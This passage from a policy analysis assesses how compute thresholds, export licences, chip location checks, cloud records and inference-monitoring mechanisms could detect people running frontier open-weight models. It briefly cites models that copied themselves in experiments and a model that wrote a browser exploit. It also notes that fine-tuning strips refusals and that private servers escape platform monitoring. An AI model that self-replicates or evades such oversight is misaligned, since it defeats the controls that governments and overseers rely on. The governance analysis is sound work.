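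The gap between the two measures is large. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Epoch AI rates one GB300 at about 25 H100s for agent work, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The same type of chip is worth less in an ordinary server, where only eight chips share fast links instead of 72. A GB300 in a full rack has 1.9 times the inference capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, so the B300 is worth roughly

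$$\frac{25}{1.9} \approx 13\text{ H100s}$$

An eight-chip B300 server therefore does as much agent work as about 105 H100s, but a limit based on arithmetic speed would count it as 18 to 20. Arithmetic speed is a poor guide because running agents requires little new arithmetic. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues used as a benchmark, the server already had over 95% of the text in its cache.

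The ratio of 25 is an estimate for one kind of work and would be smaller for short conversations. But even a much smaller ratio would be a problem for the treaty's limit. Four B300s have 1,152 GB of memory and 9 or 10 H100-equivalents of speed, so they are below both limits. If they performed as well per chip as a full server, they would do the agent work of about 50 H100s, three times what the limit appears to allow.

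Newer chips are likely to widen the gap. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 rack. This is Nvidia's own best-case measurement, and it is per megawatt rather than per chip, so it can't be multiplied directly by Epoch AI's figure of 25. It still suggests that any limit fixed in H100s will permit more inference each year.

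Equipment other than chips also affects inference output. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, in which one B300 server ran 512 coding-agent sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro for eight hours. Adding shared solid-state storage for old session text increased output 3.7-fold, because the server no longer had to reprocess text that didn't fit in its memory. Both companies sell such equipment and have an interest in the result. A limit on chip speed, memory or bandwidth would not cover the added storage.

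### Lower limits and the people they would affect

A limit designed for inference would have to be based on the size of the models it aims to cover. To include every machine that can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, the memory limit would have to fall from 1,280 GB to about 500 GB. It would then cover every server with eight H100s. Depending on what counts as chip memory, it could also cover a single Mac Studio with 512 GB. That would lower the cost of crossing the limit from half a million dollars to $11,699, the price Apple charged for the machine.

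The draft already has this problem to some extent, because it covers hardware that was not built for AI but works well for it. If all of a Mac's shared memory counts, Geerling's four Mac Studios, with 1.5 TB between them, would be a covered cluster even though they compute far more slowly than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues wanted to keep ordinary people from breaking the rules by accident, so they would probably want to exempt such machines.

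A limit on memory bandwidth could separate fast machines from slow ones. A Mac Studio reads about 0.8 TB a second, so matching 16 H100s would take more than 60 of them. But a limit at that level would still permit six B300s, just enough to hold K3's weights.

A rule that covered only machines exceeding limits on *both* memory and bandwidth would work better for trillion-parameter models. With limits of, say, 500 GB and 20 TB a second, it would cover an eight-chip H100 server but not a Mac Studio. It would also cover eight H20s, even though they total only 1.2 H100-equivalents. APFrisco's machine and others that run large models from slow memory would remain exempt, but they generate only a few tokens a second.

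The drawback is that most servers with eight modern data-centre chips would need inspection. Many of these are in large data centres that the draft would cover anyway. The others belong to universities, hospitals and companies that keep their own server for private data or to save on rental costs. The current draft would exempt an owner of one H200 server but cover OpenZeka, which has one B300 server, and Umans, which has 16 B200s.

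Even this stricter limit would miss some of the documented misuse. GLM 5.3 Flash, which wrote the $20 Chrome exploit, fits on one B200 at 4 bits. The models that copied themselves in the experiments by Air and colleagues needed one or two chips. To cover those cases, a limit would have to apply to single chips, which amounts to registering everyone who owns one. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration for all sales of H100-class chips and left it out of their draft.

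### Intrusiveness and cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up some of AI's benefits and America's technical lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could misuse central control of chips to strengthen authoritarian rule. But they argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since whoever controlled the result might have no rivals.

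That answer is much weaker as a defence of limits on inference. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone can reasonably accept inspectors in every data centre. The same inspections are harder to justify as protection against browser exploits or fake posts, because faster software updates and other defences may work better and cost less.

Large-scale inspection has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. AI servers are more widely scattered. If 1% of the roughly one million eight-chip servers estimated above were each in a separate building, inspectors would have 10,000 extra sites to visit. Moving small clusters into larger data centres would reduce that number, but their owners would have to trust someone else with their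 data and hardware.

Chips that report their own use could eventually replace many visits by inspectors. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to make such mechanisms able to resist a government covertly trying to break them. Until then, they see no alternative to keeping inspectors on site or switching the chips off.

Inspectors would also need to know much more to police inference than to police training. Training requires faster links between chips than inference does, so the coalition could slow the network in a data centre until the chips could run models but not train them. (Reinforcement learning complicates this, because most of it is inference.) But to tell whether a model was writing a company's software or attacking it, someone would have to examine what users asked and what the model produced. AI companies already do this on their own services, but Scher and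 colleagues question how thorough these checks are and warn that it might become impossible to verify how more capable models are used.

They considered this acceptable in August 2025 because existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If a model could do that, or could otherwise cause a catastrophe, they say governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures than those in their draft.

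The best argument for the limit as it stands is that a successful ban on training would keep such models from existing. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its training would have reached 10²⁴ operations after 1.6 trillion tokens of text, about a tenth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. If the treaty had been in force since it was published in November 2025, training K3 would almost certainly have been illegal, and nobody would have its weights to run. If the treaty were signed now, everyone who has already downloaded the weights would still have them.

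## What export controls, chip tracking and cloud records can see

The draft treaty would send inspectors to every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but no country has such a system. As of December 2026, governments rely on narrower records that companies create when they export chips, rent them out or use a lot of electricity. How much these records reveal depends largely on the size of the installation. The table compares one eight-chip server, which can run Kimi K3 if it has B300s; a 64-chip rack, the size Moonshot recommends for K3; and a fleet of 10,000 chips, which could run 1,250 instances of K3 on B300s.

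| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Eight-chip server | 64-chip rack | 10,000-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | US law | First buyer, if the sale needs a licence | First buyer, if the sale needs a licence | First buyers, except of smuggled chips |
| Chip location checks | US proposal | Rough location of newly exported chips | Rough location of newly exported chips | Rough location of newly exported chips |
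| Cloud customer identification | Company practice, with some legal duties | Paying customer, if someone rents it | Paying customer, if someone rents it | Paying customer; supplying chips to serve Chinese firms needs a licence |
| Data-centre reporting | EU law; US order revoked | Nothing | Nothing | Energy use, in the EU |
| Power and satellite observation | Depends on the observer, not on a law | Nothing | Nothing | A large site, if the chips are together |

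All the entries describe hardware or the person paying for it. None of these instruments shows what the chips are running.

### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,824.

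A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January relaxed the controls on China. BIS used to refuse nearly all applications to sell advanced chips there. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, don't. The bandwidth limit makes the rule better suited to restricting inference than one based on processing speed alone. However, the rule doesn't limit memory size, and two servers of licensed H200s can hold Kimi K3.

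The licence conditions create an unusually detailed record. The exporter must list any remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other places. The data centre receiving the chips must check its customers and control their access to rented computing, which under the rule includes both training and inference. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. Exports of a given chip to China can't exceed half the number sold to US customers.

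Another rule, in force since 19 November, added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says companies headquartered in the US are exempt, though exporters must report sales to them. The rule therefore covers the Malaysian route discussed earlier, but only for new sales.

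These requirements depend on where a chip goes and who owns the buyer. A Chinese university that legally buys one H200 server will appear in a licence file. An American company that buys the same server at home needs no export licence, and neither do most buyers in Western Europe. Licence records therefore omit many machines able to run a frontier model, even if everyone obeys the law.

The 10,000-chip fleet is harder to judge. Legal purchases on that scale leave plenty of paperwork, but 10,000 H100s are only 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Licensing failed to stop that much larger total, although it went to more than one buyer.

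The November rule also formally ended a US export control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the control in January 2025 for certain advanced closed-weight models, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. The control never applied to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, so its removal affects only closed weights.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

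Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was barred from buying. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud.

The new rule narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on physical chips. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. For H100s, the threshold is

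$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758\text{ chips}$$

This is 47 times the draft treaty's limit. One H100 server provides about 1% of the threshold. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers, because TPP is based on the number format in which a chip scores highest and B300s are especially fast at 4 bits. A rack of 64 B300s reaches roughly 30% of the threshold, and a little over 200 would reach all of it. Those 200 chips could run about 1,600 sessions of Kimi K3, assuming 64 sessions per server as in OpenZeka's test.

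Like the draft treaty's speed limit, the threshold does not account for memory. A fleet of 758 H100s has the same TPP as a fleet of 758 H200s, but in the documented set-up the H100s could run 23 instances of K3 and the H200s could run 47.

The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work as a single system. This suits training better than inference, because separate sites can run the same model without sharing work.

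The threshold may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to the companies concerned have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

A provider that supplies hundreds of chips to one customer now has good reason to find out who owns that customer. But neither 2026 rule requires every cloud provider to identify every customer. In June, two members of Congress proposed the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary.

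Large providers already keep some of the necessary records for business reasons. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all link requests to an authenticated account. This is less thorough than a bank's full identity check. The records also may not last long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days.

What a provider can learn also depends on what it sells. A company that runs a model for its customers can read their requests, unless it has promised not to. A company that rents out a whole server normally knows only who pays, how long the machine runs and how much data passes through it. Renting eight B300s for the 48 hours of a Firefox attack costs about $870 to $1,150, which is an ordinary amount for a server rental.

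Even the providers that could read Epoch AI's requests for the Firefox attacks did not flag them. Customer identification would have given investigators a name afterwards, which helps punish a crime but does little to prevent one.

### Where a chip is

The main proposal for tracking chips after their sale is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require exported chips to have a way to check whether they have ended up in a forbidden country. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening export controls.

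The Act is not yet law. Congressional leaders plan to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says his was the last approval needed. One of those two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses most such sales, so the bill would mainly stop the government from relaxing its policy.

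A location check could rely on inspections, statements by the company that has the chips, or signals from the chips themselves. The signal method rests on simple physics. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

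If a computer in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so the chip isn't in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be congested.

Experts and industry publicly disagree about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, that they could do it, according to Foster. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. In December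 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The basic ability therefore seems to exist, though it is less clear how well it would work against an uncooperative owner.

The Act wouldn't necessarily require the signal method. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that inspections work only if they are random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do. The wording allows surprise visits but doesn't require them.

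The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law this month, chips exported as late as December 2027 might have no such mechanism. The requirement would also apply when someone re-exports an older chip or transfers it within a foreign country, but it would do little about chips smugglers have already delivered.

Old chips matter much less for training than for inference. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips in use at the end of 2027 will provide only about 16% of the total two years later. Someone who relied on them to train a frontier model would fall steadily behind. But the amount of hardware needed to run Kimi K3 stays the same, so eight B300s bought in 2026 will run it just as well in 2029 if they still work.

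Location checks would also miss an owner who misuses chips that are where they should be, for example by running stolen weights on a server in Ohio or Munich.

### Data-centre reports, electricity and satellites

US President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI contained a reporting rule for large computing clusters. The rule applied to data centres with a maximum capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Reaching that threshold takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. A fleet of 10,000 H100s would have reached a fifth of it, and 10,000 B300s about half, so the rule would probably have missed all three installations in the table.

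The order was written for large training runs. Caputo argues that rules of this kind were practical because training needed so much hardware that governments had only a few companies to watch. He expected this to change if companies found other ways to improve their models. Training runs have since kept growing, so those few companies are still worth watching, but others can also run open-weight models.

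The European Union has a lower threshold for a different purpose. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. An eight-chip B300 server draws 14 kW and a group of 64 chips draws about 115 kW, so neither would meet the threshold alone. The 10,000-chip fleet would draw 13 to 18 MW before cooling, depending on the chip. Its operator would have to report, but the energy figures wouldn't show which model was running or even that the equipment was for AI.

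American grid operators may soon have more information about large computing sites. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reports that proposed standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the grid, went to its board in October. They would apply to qualifying data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency operations. The standards are meant to keep the grid stable, and cryptocurrency mines and fleets of AI agents can pose much the same problem for stability.

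Electricity use is almost no help in detecting the smaller installations. A single server draws about as much power as an electric car charging at home, and a 64-chip group draws less than one roadside fast charger can supply, so a utility has no reason to ask about either.

A fleet that draws 13 to 18 MW uses as much electricity as 11,000 to 15,000 average American homes. If it is all in one place, the utility will certainly know about the load, and a satellite may show cooling equipment and a substation. But 10,000 GB300s fit into 139 racks, which an ordinary commercial data centre can easily hold. An analyst couldn't tell from a photograph of the roof whether the building was running AI agents or storing a bank's records. Satellites are much more useful for finding sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, because few industries need that much power.

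Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes another US proposal, the China AI Power Report Act, under which the government would assess China's chips, data centres and computing capacity once a year for three years. This could improve estimates of China's chip fleet, but it wouldn't identify who was running a particular model.

### Ordinary business and misuse look alike

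A government that could locate every AI server would still have to work out which ones to worry about, which is harder. Leading AI developers used only about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A wide range of other companies and institutions used the rest, so it is not suspicious for a business, hospital or university to run a large model on its own server all day.

Screening is difficult when very few servers are used for crime. Suppose that 100 of the world's roughly one million eight-chip servers are running a model for a serious crime, and that a test of their power use or network traffic gives the right answer 99% of the time. It would flag 99 of the 100, but also about 10,000 others, so only about one in a hundred flagged servers would be involved in a serious crime. No known test is anywhere near this accurate, because the criminal and the innocent owner may be running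 the same model with the same software.

More detailed technical records would still not show a user's purpose. In a mixture-of-experts model, a provider could log which experts handle each request, and Ansari suggests using these patterns to distinguish types of work, such as writing code or recalling facts. But the code for a browser attack and the code for a security test of the same browser would both count as code. To tell them apart, the provider would still have to read the requests and know who made them and why.

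The November rule already requires some judgement of this kind, because it has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a website shows. A provider that relies on the exception has to know what its customer is running.

Reading everyone's requests would also seriously intrude on their privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring each use of a model affects privacy far more directly than monitoring each training run, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology.

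### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's taxonomy is the fullest account of what governments could ask of a cooperating provider. It covers six ways to monitor inference, seven to verify the resulting evidence and seven to restrict what a model or its user can do. Each method has one of four readiness ratings.

| Readiness | Expected wait | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | None | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying accounts, filtering output, suspending a service |
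| Near-term | 2–3 years | 2 | Logging which experts a model uses; running it in a secure enclave |
| Requires research | 5–10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer; hardware certificates for each answer |
| Speculative | Unknown | 1 | Measuring the electricity used by each request |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that can prove to an outsider what software it is running. Nvidia already documents this feature for the H100 and B200, but none of the four providers offers it through its model service. Ansari therefore thinks business decisions, rather than missing technology, are holding it back.

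The "currently deployable" rating is generous, because it means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. Providers count tokens for billing, for example, but those counts may not be reliable evidence for a regulator. The mechanisms that track where inference happens have the same rating, but they record the region that handled a request, not the physical chip.

Ansari also rates how well each mechanism would withstand twelve kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of skill and four roles: developing a model, running it as a service, using it or fine-tuning it. Adding up the published ratings gives 154 combinations of mechanism and adversary in which the mechanism applies. It is adequate in 38 of them, about a quarter. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness, agreeing on five and rating the other two one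 step more cautiously. Individual scores are debatable, but small changes to them wouldn't alter the overall result.

The ratings do not cover open-weight models on private hardware, where Ansari expects mechanisms that depend on a platform to lose their effectiveness. On a private server, the person a regulator would want to monitor controls the logs, filters and off switch. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals the developer trained into the model, and no outside provider can impose other limits.

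Enclaves and hardware certificates are partial exceptions, since chip makers could build them into every chip. But proving what a machine runs helps only if someone has the right to demand the proof, and none of the laws described above gives anyone that right over the eight-chip server in its owner's basement.

### What a large fleet can't avoid

Ansari's conclusion is much more worrying for one server than for 10,000 chips, because large fleets leave traces that don't depend on software or the owner's cooperation. These traces grow with the fleet.

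| | Eight chips | 64 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $200,000–400,000 | $1.6–3.2 million | $250–500 million |
| Rent per year, as B300s | $160,000–210,000 | $1.3–1.7 million | $200–260 million |
| Power before cooling | 10–14 kW | 80–115 kW | 13–18 MW |
| Unexpected interruptions | One in nine months | One a month | Five a day |

The purchase prices assume $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, the range from the smuggling cases. The last row is based on Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, most of them caused by hardware. A broken chip disrupts inference less than training because it stops one instance instead of the whole run, but somebody still has to repair it. One technician could look after a 64-chip rack in a few hours a month. A 10,000-chip fleet needs permanent staff, spare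 parts and supply contracts, which means many people know it exists.

Few organisations can spend $250 million on chips, and banks, suppliers and former employees could all provide information about those that do. Two very large cases dominate Epoch AI's smuggling list, which is some evidence that large operations may be easier to detect. However, large cases would dominate the total even if investigators found large and small ones equally often.

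Identifying a buyer may not be enough to locate its chips. In one of those two cases, Megaspeed's imports were on record, but the location of about 50,000 of its chips is still unknown. That is enough chips for five of the fleets in the table.

Dispersing a fleet makes it even harder to find. If the same 10,000 chips were spread over 156 sites of 64 chips each, each site would draw about 115 kW and the fleet would never appear as a single large load. The owner would still have to pay for all the chips and employ people to maintain them. Purchase and staff records are therefore more likely than electricity meters or satellites to reveal a dispersed fleet, but investigators have to connect many small transactions to the same owner.
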